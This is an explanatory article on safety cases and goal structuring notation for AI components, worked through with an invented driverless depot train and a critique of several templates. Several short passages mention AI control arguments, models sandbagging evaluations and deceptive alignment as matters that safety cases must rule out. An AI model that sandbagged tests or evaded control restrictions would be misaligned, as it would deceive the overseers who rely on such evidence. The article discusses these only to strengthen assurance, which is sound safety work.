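# Safety case templates for AI components: bounded-fault claims, independence and reproducible evidence

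## What a safety case is and how goal structuring notation draws one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, military aircraft and railways, usually so that a regulator or customer can decide whether to let the system into service. Test results and design records do not show on their own that a system is safe, so a safety case explains in writing why they are enough, and others can then challenge that explanation.

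British nuclear inspectors work from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which applies the term "safety case" to the whole set of safety documents for a site and calls for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, prefers "assurance case", a wider term that also covers security and other properties, and contrasts assurance cases with checklists. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, describes 71 objectives for developers but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes software safe. The checklist has a very good record, but that record comes from systems much like one another, so a developer with a new kind of component cannot rely on it.

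### Where the practice came from

Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. After the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the government created a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Rushby dates the first nuclear safety cases to the years after the fire and the legal duty to write them to 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also gives 1965 as the formal start.

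Two disasters led other industries to adopt safety cases. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and another on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of the industry adopting them. Other things also changed after the disaster, so this figure doesn't show how much of the drop was due to safety cases.

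Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, British engineers considering an American reactor with a computer-based shutdown system found no good way to fit computers into the narrative, and they began to require an explicit argument linking evidence to safety goals. Most authors still wrote that argument as continuous prose. In 1995, the researchers Wilson, Kelly and McDermid complained that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to find the reasoning in them.

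Researchers at the University of York devised goal structuring notation (GSN), a graphical notation for safety arguments, in the early 1990s to address this problem. A group of users has since standardised it, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) published the third version of their rules, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, in 2021. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the rail, automotive, medical and defence industries among the users of safety cases. AI developers started using them later. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks.

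### A depot train with two detectors

This section illustrates the parts of an argument with an invented system, a driverless train that moves around a depot where people, tools and other vehicles may be on the track. Detector A looks for obstacles with a camera. Detector B, from another supplier, uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Both detectors are learned models, trained on examples instead of programmed with rules for what an obstacle looks like. Either detector can stop the train on its own.

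Under the safety requirement, each detector may miss at most 1 obstacle in 1,000, and both may miss the same obstacle at most 1 time in 100,000. The operator set these limits, and nobody has yet shown that the detectors meet them. Whether A and B meet the second limit depends on how independent their misses are as well as on how good each detector is.

### The elements of GSN

GSN has six core elements and a mark for unfinished work. The table defines each, following SCSC, and gives wording that might appear in a safety case for the train.

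| Element | Drawn as | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as one complete sentence | "Detector A misses no more than 1 obstacle in 1,000" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning between a goal and the goals below it | "Argument from a trial on typical depot obstacles" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Trial report for detector A" |
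| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy | "Detector A, as supplied for the trial" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | "The trial obstacles resemble those in the depot" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a goal or strategy, or for its wording | "The operator's rules accept trial evidence" |
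| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | A claim that the author has not yet supported | "Detector B misses no more than 1 obstacle in 1,000" |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs downwards, from a goal to a strategy, a solution or another goal, or from a strategy to a goal. An arrow with a hollow head means "in context of" and runs to a context, assumption or justification. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself, even through other elements.

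Five of these nodes are enough for a small argument. The top goal is that detector A misses no more than 1 obstacle in 1,000. A solid arrow leads down from it to the strategy, an argument from a trial on typical depot obstacles, and a hollow arrow leads from the strategy to the assumption that the trial obstacles resemble those in the depot. A second goal, "Detector A met its limit in the trial", is below the strategy, and the solution, the trial report, is below that goal. The report supports the lower goal, which supports the top goal as long as the assumption holds.

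A reviewer can now object to one node and leave the others alone. The trial report may be flawless while the top goal is false, because the trial took place in dry weather and the depot is often in fog. SCSC gives a similar case, a control system whose developers built the primary protection to a demanding safety integrity level (a grade of rigour) and the secondary protection to a lower one. Reviewers looking at the diagram could reasonably ask whether anyone had shown that those levels suited the hazards. The diagram alone cannot settle that question. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and Rushby adds that engineers have no generally accepted method for grading arguments that give strong support but fall short of proof.

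A context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the node it is attached to. The author need not repeat it, so in a case of many pages, a reader who starts at a page lower in the argument may never see it. A justification applies only to its own node. When two strategies are attached to one goal, the goal needs both, and a reader who treats the second as a backup will think the case is stronger than it is.

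Rushby finds the notation too loose in places. Safety case writers may connect a goal directly to its subgoals, with no strategy between them, because they think the reasoning is obvious, and readers may then supply different reasoning. Context nodes are worse because readers may disagree about whether a node is a definition or a claim. For example, one reader may take "Detector A, as supplied for the trial" as a definition of "detector A", while another may take it as a claim that the detector now on the train is the one from the trial, which somebody ought to check. Rushby would drop context nodes altogether. Definitions could be linked from the diagram, and claims that need checking would become assumptions. This is sound advice for a component that can change after the trial, since a reviewer is more likely to challenge an assumption than a context node.

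The other common notation is claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard. A CAE claim corresponds to a GSN goal, an argument to a strategy and evidence to a solution. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that can be assessed as true or false. The written justification for each step tends to be longer in CAE than in GSN.

### Fault, error and failure

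A safety argument needs to distinguish faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years and becomes active only when it produces an error. Many errors never reach the outside of the system and so never cause failures.

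Suppose the supplier trained detector A on no pictures of grey tarpaulins. This leaves a fault in the model that stays dormant until a grey tarpaulin lies on the track. Detector A then computes "track clear", which is an error in the state of the train. If B detects the tarpaulin, the train stops and no failure of the train occurs. If B misses it too, the train runs into the tarpaulin.

Which name applies depends on where one draws the boundary. To an engineer looking at detector A alone, the missed tarpaulin is a failure, because A's service is to detect obstacles. To an engineer looking at the whole train, it is an internal error that B may still catch. The train's two limits also apply at different boundaries, with 1 in 1,000 limiting the failures of one detector and 1 in 100,000 limiting the failures of the pair.

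Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described the job badly. Learned components are vulnerable to this kind of failure. For example, a supplier who reads "obstacle" in a requirement as "person or vehicle" can deliver a detector that passes every agreed test but ignores a toolbox.

### Why a trained model strains the method

Conventional engineering is dependable at turning a specification into a working product. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the implementation against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents instead to the requirements and the analysis behind them. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a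 fault in a single sensor.

Verification has worked because engineers understand how the implementation behaves. They can read the code, analyse it and test it against a design that people wrote. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Training determines whether a model counts a tarpaulin as an obstacle, and the supplier finds out by running the finished model on test cases. A trained model therefore makes verification less reliable, while requirements and hazard analysis remain as hard as before. In a GSN diagram, the solutions under a goal about detector A are mostly test reports, and each needs an assumption that the tests resemble the depot.

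Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers rely too heavily on tests of the finished product. Aircraft are safe to fly, they point out, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one step among many. They want a safety case to start with development and continue until the system goes out of service. For the train, that would mean recording how each supplier chose and labelled its training examples, and those records might well have exposed the missing tarpaulins. But only tests or experience in service can show how often the trained detector misses an obstacle.

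When engineers cannot fully verify a component, they usually add a second one to compensate for it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a guard, a relatively simple check that runs alongside the doubtful component and that engineers can assure strongly. The depot train has a second detector, B, but B is also a trained model, so the doubts about A apply to it too.

A supplier also cannot settle the question of safety before delivery, because safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never certifies software separately. Camera detector A might be good enough in a lit shed but inadequate in an open yard at dusk. Its supplier can provide test results and describe the test conditions, but the train's operator has to build the safety argument for this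 depot.

A supplier may also change the model while it is in use. On a British nuclear site, a licence condition enforced by the Office for Nuclear Regulation requires adequate documentation to justify the safety of a modification to an existing facility. But a supplier can retrain detector B and send the new version over a network in an afternoon, and the operator may not notice because the housing, lidar and product name stay the same. Bloomfield and Rushby list the distribution of updates as a risk of AI services and recall the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world.

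After such an update, the trial report for B describes a detector that is no longer on the train. The operator may still use the old results, but only with an argument that the new version is equivalent to the old one in the respects that matter. Engineers use an established form of this argument, which Rushby calls "substitution", when they upgrade conventional products. With ordinary software, they can often list the lines that changed and trace what depends on them. But retraining can alter a model's response to any input, including obstacles that the old version detected easily, so the operator will usually have to test again.

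## Safety case templates for AI components

The operator of the depot train has to argue that detectors A and B each meet their own limit, and argue it again whenever a supplier retrains either model. Much of the wording stays the same each time, so engineers reuse it as a template, which is a safety argument with blanks for the system, the numbers and the evidence, as in "{Detector} misses no more than {limit}". A pattern is a smaller reusable piece, such as an argument from trial results, which an engineer can combine with others inside a template. A finished case fills in every blank for one system in one place, so a reviewer can judge whether it is true, which isn't possible while the blanks remain.

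Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, credit the idea of patterns to Kelly, one of the York researchers who had complained about safety cases written in prose. Later authors use the word "pattern" loosely. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a pattern as a fragment, but their four patterns run from a top claim all the way down to the evidence.

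Templates also differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes two extremes: a legal form for a will, where lawyers have done the thinking and the user fills in the details, and a Microsoft Word template, which handles routine matters and leaves the hard part to the writer. The paper offers its own templates as scaffolding, with enough discussion around each for users to work out what their system needs.

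### How GSN marks a blank

GSN has a set of extra marks for patterns and templates. The definitions below follow SCSC, and the examples come from the train.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Words in brackets, with a small triangle under the element | The user must replace the words with a specific value | "{Detector} misses no more than {limit}" |
| Triangle and diamond together under the element | The element needs a specific value and also further support | "{Detector} copes with {weather}", with no evidence yet |
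| Solid ball on an arrow | The branch repeats, as often as the label states | One goal for each type of obstacle |
| Hollow ball on an arrow | The user may leave the branch out | A goal about night running |
| Solid diamond where an arrow splits | The user picks some of the branches, for example "1 of 2" | Trial results or service records |

A solid ball without a label means one or more branches, so an author who would also allow zero has to state that. A ball before a choice repeats the whole choice, while a ball on one branch after the choice repeats only that branch.

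Besides the diagram, SCSC wants a pattern to include a written description that covers, among other things, its purpose, when it applies, the work that remains after using it, and common mistakes. Before delivering a finished case, the author must fill in or remove every mark in the table.

The one exception is an argument that repeats the same structure many times, which the author may deliver with its blanks and a table of the values that fill them. SCSC uses the word "template" only for this combination, which is narrower than its use in most writing about AI. In one example from the standard, aircraft software contributes to three hazards for brake control and two for fuel control. The argument includes an optional safety requirement, but the table does not record whether it applies, so two readers could build different arguments from the same data. An empty cell is also ambiguous, because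 it may mean "not needed here" or "forgotten".

### When a filled blank breaks the argument

An argument can have every blank filled and still fail. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give a simple template in which this can happen. It supports claims that every member x of a set S has some property P. The user divides S into smaller sets X₁ to Xₙ and argues for each of them separately. The argument is sound if the smaller sets together cover the whole of S, or in symbols

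S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ.

Suppose the operator wants to claim that detector A can detect every type of obstacle in the depot, and fills in the blanks with people, vehicles and tools. All three lower goals may be true and well supported. But a tarpaulin is none of these, so the top goal may be false even though the diagram has no marks left on it.

In the earlier paper *PLACIDUS*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024) call such templates "only conditionally valid" and say that many templates are of this kind. They write the template and its condition in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and prove that the argument holds whenever the condition does. The proof covers only the logic, so someone still has to inspect a depot to find out what is in it.

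A user who divides a claim about a rate into groups has to check that the groups do not overlap, as well as that they cover every obstacle. Suppose a trial has 1,100 obstacles, of which 1,000 are people and 1,000 are in shadow, so that 900 are both. Detector A misses one person in full light and one toolbox in shadow. It meets the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 in each group, but overall it has missed 2 in 1,100, which is nearly twice the limit.

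GSN has no symbol for such conditions. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), it provides no way to specify rules for filling in a pattern, and people often fill patterns in by hand. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a data format for safety cases, does have an element for these rules, but a person still has to apply any rule written in plain English. A GSN author can put the condition in the pattern's written description, but a reviewer who receives only the finished diagram will not see it.

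### Templates for autonomous systems and trained components

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates at Adelard for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor based on machine learning and changes to the system over time. They use CAE notation with a small set of standard steps called blocks. One block splits a claim into parts. Another, substitution, is the argument from equivalence that engineers use after an upgrade. Each block has a side claim, which states why the step is legitimate. In the depot example, "these types include every obstacle" would be a side claim. The diagrams often omit side claims to save space, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a real case would need them.

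The sensor template requires results from real and simulated trials, and evidence about development, including whether the data were adequate and how the training went. The monitor template is for a system with guards that check its environment, health and behaviour. This template requires evidence for each guard and a justification for the way they combine.

Users must also deal with defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. A typical one is "The coverage of testing was insufficient". Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters for each template, and they held two workshops where outside experts looked for more. They would like to turn the remaining doubts into a numerical confidence in the claim, but they describe the method as a research topic. Often, engineers simply judge that a doubt no longer matters.

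Researchers at the University of York publish their patterns in GSN. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a set of patterns for a model trained for one purpose, such as identifying pedestrians. An AMLAS user has to supply the safety requirements that the wider system places on the model, metrics for those requirements, and a justification of the training and test data.

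The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument includes AMLAS in a safety case for a whole system. An ethics argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness. A system argument covers hazards and their controls, including redundancy, diversity, monitoring and human oversight. AMLAS supplies the argument for purpose-built models. A separate argument for general-purpose models uses evidence from evaluations, audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

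This division suits the depot train. Detector A's limit of 1 miss in 1,000 would enter AMLAS as a safety requirement. The limit of 1 in 100,000 for both detectors belongs in the system argument, because neither supplier knows enough about the other's product to argue for that limit.

### Templates for frontier models

Habli and colleagues point out that safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually address whether a model has dangerous capabilities, without specifying where people will use it. The best-known template of this kind, *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), supports the claim that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

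The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the steps in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. The template's user begins with risk models, each made up of an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In one, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. AISI argues that the user need consider only the easiest attacks, because a model incapable of those is very likely incapable of harder ones. The user then turns the risk models into practice hacking tasks, and consults experts or runs baseline experiments to confirm that the tasks fairly represent real attacks. Finally, the user supplies test results, with reasons to think that the testers drew out the model's full ability and that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately doing badly).

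Each step can fail separately. The tasks may be easier than real attacks, or the list may omit the attack that matters. If a developer publishes only a test score, outsiders have to guess whether the argument has such flaws. AISI gives this as a main reason for writing the argument down, since critics can then say exactly where they disagree.

Later frontier cases make other claims. Lee and colleagues describe a case about safeguards against misuse, which calls for threat models, red-teaming results and plans for responding to incidents. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause serious harm and argues that restrictions prevent it. The developer must also show that nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or modify the model to get around the restrictions. Other researchers have worked on dynamic safety cases, whose claims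 depend on measurements from the running system. Several of the works Feakins and colleagues list have "sketch" or "example" in the title, and a user would have to turn these into templates before filling them in.

### The CSIRO framework

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies to bring this scattered work together. They found the same gaps in many of them. Authors claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone had assessed the baseline or how many failures were acceptable. Many didn't say whether their evidence was independent, recent or reproducible. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment. The CSIRO template therefore requires users to declare any baseline or threshold, the quality criteria for the evidence and the changes that would call for a new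 assessment. Lee and colleagues also outline software for building, checking and storing such cases.

The framework sorts claims into three main types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe outright, or at least as safe as some other system. A constrained claim applies only under stated conditions, for instance "safe on text from internal sources". Some constrained claims concern a failure envelope, a tested range outside which the system must stop or hand over to a person. A capability-limited claim is based on what the system cannot do, either because engineers have cut off its access to tools and networks or because of a limit in the model itself.

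An argument may rest on several layers of protection, a comparison, an estimate of risk, an explanation of past failures, a limit on capabilities or compliance with a standard. The evidence may come from tests, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating records or study of a model's internal workings. The types overlap on purpose, so compliance with a guideline, for example, counts as both an argument about risk and an argument about standards.

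A user with the train's two limits would want to know where each template has room for them.

| Template | Limit on faults | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | The user states reliability as a property of the sensor, then as requirements | A side claim justifies the combination of guards |
| AMLAS | A safety requirement with its metric | A matter for the system argument |
| BIG argument | In the AMLAS part | Redundancy and diversity are among the system controls |
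| Cyber inability | A threshold for test results, which the template leaves unset | Not among the main steps |
| Lee and colleagues | A numerical threshold, a baseline or a failure envelope | A "barrier argument" from independent safeguards; independence is also a criterion for evidence |

Most of these templates have a place for numbers, and Dong and colleagues have built templates around a probability of failure. But a number in a template does not always set a limit on faults. In one example, Lee and colleagues describe an organisation that accepts risk scores up to 0.25 and deploys a new system that scores 0.18. They do not explain in the example what the score counts or under what conditions it was measured.

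The templates handle independence less well. Lee and colleagues define a barrier argument as one that demonstrates that several independent safeguards exist. In their example, human review takes over if an automatic content filter fails, but nothing shows that a document that deceives the filter won't also deceive the reviewer. The train's two detectors would fit the same definition, and the finished diagram might omit the fact that fog affects both cameras and lidar. The criterion for evidence does not solve this problem, because it concerns whether two test reports are independent, and independent reports can describe detectors that fail together.

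### The tender-evaluation case study

Lee and colleagues applied their framework to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Normally two officials score each bid separately and settle any differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, the language model GPT-4o replaced one official and received the bid and the scoring criteria in its prompt. No bid has a score that everyone accepts as correct, so Lee and colleagues made the comparative claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In a trial with 200 synthetic tenders, the rate of inconsistent reviews was 2.8% for the model paired with a human and 3.0% for two humans. They conclude that the AI-based process can safely work alongside the existing one or partly replace it.

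The figures give that conclusion little support. The pattern requires the difference between the two processes, Δ, to be no larger than a margin δ, here 5%. That difference is −0.2 percentage points, but elsewhere the case study uses Δ for the 2.8% rate itself. The first definition would allow inconsistency of up to 8%, which is 5 points above the human rate, while the second would cap it at 5% regardless of the human rate.

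The trial was also small. With 200 tenders, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. If each tender counts once, 2.8% corresponds to five or six inconsistent reviews, and the true rate could be as high as 5.2% or 5.8% at the 95% confidence level, both above the cap. Lee and colleagues may have averaged several scores for each tender, which would change the calculation, but they report no confidence interval.

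A larger trial would still have measured agreement, which is an awkward way to judge a second reviewer whose job is to catch the first one's mistakes, because two reviewers with the same blind spot will tend to agree. Lee and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by not training the model on past evaluations, which would have inflated its agreement with officials. But the model and the officials might both be too generous to well-written bids, for example, and that shared error would have counted as consistency. An operator who judged detector B by how often it agreed with detector A would be making the same mistake.

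### Are frontier safety cases really safety cases?

Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, and they doubt that frontier developers have borrowed much more than the name from other industries. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues covers a "deployment window" and concentrates on the decision to deploy. Hilton and colleagues at AISI discuss development too, but propose a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that decisions at one stage affect all the others. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weaker systems, and they suspect the reverse. Frontier authors justify safety cases by their long use in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if those authors leave out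 the methods those industries use.

Feakins and colleagues make a more technical complaint about the cyber inability template. It links the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" to evidence with no argument in between. They think this misses the point of the notation, which is to explain why the evidence is good enough.

Attaching evidence directly to a claim is acceptable in itself. GSN allows an arrow from a goal to a solution, one of Bloomfield and colleagues' CAE blocks exists for this purpose, and Feakins and colleagues do it in their own example. Whether the evidence is enough depends on how much the claim covers. A test report can directly support "the model solved none of these tasks". To accept "no risk of novel cyberattack", a reader also needs reasons to believe that the tasks represent real attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The criticism of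 the broader claim is therefore fair, but it could be met by adding a narrower claim and an argument connecting it to the broader one.

AISI calls the template a proof of concept and says that a full safety case would also include arguments about safety culture and staff training. It limits the template to models of fairly low capability. AISI expects confidence in the argument to fall as test results approach a danger threshold, because there is less certainty that the tests capture the real risk and that the model isn't sandbagging.

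That answers the complaint about organisations better than the one about development. If a developer removed dangerous material from the training data, a record of the removal would be a second reason to believe that the model lacks a skill, and it would not depend on the model performing to its full ability in a test. Feakins and colleagues mention this measure for biological and chemical weapons. They also include development in their own GSN example, which covers weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Their example is also an outline, because they support its goals with published research rather than results for a particular model.

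Safety engineers worried that safety cases could turn into paperwork long before anyone wrote templates for AI. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 as a warning of this. They also report critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work. Industries adopt them because the idea seems sensible.

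Templates could make safety cases easier to write without making anyone think more carefully. Lee and colleagues recommend them partly because teams with no experience of safety cases now often have to assess AI systems. But these teams are also the least likely to notice that a list of obstacles is incomplete. Lee and colleagues also suggest that language models could draft safety cases, though studies so far have found the drafts inaccurate and poorly supported by evidence unless people review them.

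Defeaters are probably the best protection the current templates offer, because having to write down reasons for doubt prompts users to look for some, though a user in a hurry can still write "none". In the depot, "the list of obstacle types may be incomplete" would be reason enough to walk round the yard and look for types it omits.

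## What a bounded-fault claim says

A bounded-fault claim limits how often, how many times, how far or how long a component may fail under stated conditions. No standard appears to define the term, which is a convenient label for claims that engineers make under several names. Filling in the template "{Detector} misses no more than {limit}" gives a reviewer a number, but the reviewer also has to know what counts as a miss and in what conditions the limit applies.

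### Four kinds of bound

| Bound on | Well formed | Badly formed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | "In daylight, detector A fails to report at most 1 in 1,000 of the obstacles the train meets in this depot before it reaches the braking point" | "Detector A is 99.9% accurate" |
| Number and kind | "At most one of the two detectors is faulty at any moment, and a faulty detector sends no data" | "The train tolerates a single failure" |
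| Size | "In daylight, for every obstacle within 40 metres, detector B's distance reading is within 0.5 metres of the true distance" | "Detector B is accurate to half a metre" |
| Duration | "If detector A loses an obstacle that is still in view, it reports the obstacle again within 0.5 seconds of losing it" | "Detector A recovers quickly" |

A bound on rate usually limits the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a component fails when the system calls on it to act. The operational profile, Q, is the probability distribution of inputs the component will meet in use. If the component's output depends only on its input, and F is the set of inputs on which it fails, the claim is

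Q(F) ≤ p.

The phrase "99.9% accurate" leaves out both Q and F. If only 1 picture in 1,000 contains an obstacle, a detector that always reports a clear track is 99.9% accurate.

For components that run continuously, engineers limit failures per hour instead. Aviation's best-known limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for each system whose failure could be catastrophic. *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) explains where this number comes from. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 100 million hours. If each aircraft has ten such systems, this limit allows about one such failure over the fleet's life.

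A claim that bounds the number and kind of faults has the form "at most f of the n components are faulty at once, and every fault is of a listed kind". The badly formed version in the table omits both the kind of failure and the unit that fails. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) defines that unit as a set of parts that share something a single fault can affect, such as a power supply, and that engineers assume to fail independently of other sets. If detectors A and B share a power supply, they count as one unit, and "a single failure" can disable both.

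A bound on size limits the distance between the output and the correct value. In *Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) use a more general form, in which the output must stay inside a "validity domain" at every moment after start-up. "Accurate to half a metre" is not a bound if it describes only the average error, because a detector with a small average error can still occasionally be 10 metres out. Some components cannot have a size bound because their output can't be slightly wrong, as when detector A reports only "obstacle" or "clear".

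A bound on duration must specify when timing starts. Kopetz treats the time to detect a failure and the time to repair the damage separately. A supplier who starts timing at detection could truthfully promise recovery in half a second from a fault that went unnoticed for a minute. The network design Kopetz describes for vehicles with no mechanical backup can recover from a single failure within two rounds of communication. A round is the time in which every computer has its turn to transmit.

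### The fault hypothesis and its coverage

A fault-tolerant system keeps working when some of its parts fail. Its designers decide in advance what kinds of faults it must tolerate, and how many, and record this in a fault hypothesis. Kopetz considers the fault hypothesis the most important document in the design. It also states how often each kind of failure occurs, how the system detects one and how long recovery takes, so most of the bounds in the table would appear in it. Kopetz wants a separate "never-give-up" strategy for faults outside the hypothesis, such as a burst of interference that briefly stops all communication and more than one computer.

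The hypothesis may turn out to be wrong. Assumption coverage is the probability that the faults that occur are of the kind and number assumed. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, uses it to limit what any design can achieve. Let C mean that the system behaves correctly and X that the fault hypothesis holds. Then

P(C) = P(C | X) × P(X) + ε,

where ε is the probability that the hypothesis fails and the system behaves correctly anyway. In a perfect design, P(C | X) is 1, which leaves P(X) + ε. The designers have no argument for ε, because they prepared only for X, so the highest reliability they can justify is P(X), the assumption coverage.

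Suppose the depot train has flawless brakes and wiring and always stops if at least one detector reports the obstacle. Its fault hypothesis is that at most one detector misses any given obstacle. If both detectors miss the same 1 obstacle in 10,000, the train will hit it however good the rest of the design is. The operator's limit of 1 joint miss in 100,000 therefore requires assumption coverage of 99.999%.

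Designers can raise the coverage by assuming less about how components fail, but they then need more components. In Powell's model, a system needs k + 1 units to tolerate k failures if failed units always crash (stop and send nothing), and 3k + 1 if a failed unit may do anything. Powell works through a case in which each unit fails on average once in five years and a mission lasts 10 hours. The table gives the approximate number of missions per billion in which the fault hypothesis fails under that model.

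| Design | 98% of failures are crashes | 99.9% are crashes | All are crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, no failure tolerated | 228,000 | 228,000 | 228,000 |
| Two units, one crash tolerated | 9,200 | 510 | 50 |
| Three units, two crashes tolerated | 13,700 | 680 | Under 1 |
| Four units, one failure of any kind tolerated | 310 | 310 | 310 |

Unless all or very nearly all failures are crashes, a third unit makes matters worse, because it adds another unit that can fail in a way nobody prepared for. The percentages in the first two columns are realistic for computer hardware. Kopetz reports experiments in which engineers injected faults and looked for components that sent messages at the wrong time, which is more dangerous than falling silent. Silent failures outnumbered mistimed messages by about 50 to 1 with no error detector and by about 1,000 to 1 with a detector in the component itself.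 With an independent detector outside the component, the engineers saw no mistimed messages.

A trained model usually keeps sending output when it fails. When detector A misses a tarpaulin, it sends "clear" as promptly as usual. The claim that "a faulty detector sends no data" is well formed, but its assumption coverage would be close to zero for this kind of fault. Powell's figures also depend on units failing independently, which nobody has shown for A and B.

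### Byzantine faults and voting models

A component that may do anything can send different messages to different recipients. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's paper. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes generals trying to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. With three generals, one traitor is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. With a fourth general, the lieutenant gets another report and can follow the majority.

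In general, n components can reach agreement despite f Byzantine faults only if

n ≥ 3f + 1,

so more than two-thirds must be sound. The reason is easiest to see if a decision needs the support of 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 components. Any two groups of that size have at least f + 1 members in common. At least one of those is sound, and a sound component does not support two conflicting decisions. The condition also requires that messages arrive intact, that recipients know who sent them and that a missing message is noticeable. If components can sign messages in a way that nobody can forge, the two-thirds requirement disappears.

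Byzantine faults can occur without malice. Kopetz describes a braking command slightly out of specification, which the computers on the two left wheels accept and those on the right reject, causing the car to swerve.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying the same condition to AI. To tolerate one faulty model, a developer would run four, preferably with different designs and training data, and act only on an output that enough of them support. This would be a good defence if an attacker took over one model, or if one model sent inconsistent messages. It is a weaker defence against ordinary mistakes.

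The number f is an assumption, and the proposal gives no way to find out how often it holds. Four copies of a model with the same gap in their training data can all be wrong at once. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found that two instances of one model failed together on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. Classical Byzantine fault tolerance works for any f faults, however they arise, so *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) is not quite right to describe it as assuming independent failures. Independence matters when estimating how likely the number of faults is to stay within f. deVadoss and Artzt recommend diversity for this reason, but they do not use it to calculate assumption coverage. They also write that a majority of correct models assures a correct outcome, although their own condition requires more than two-thirds.

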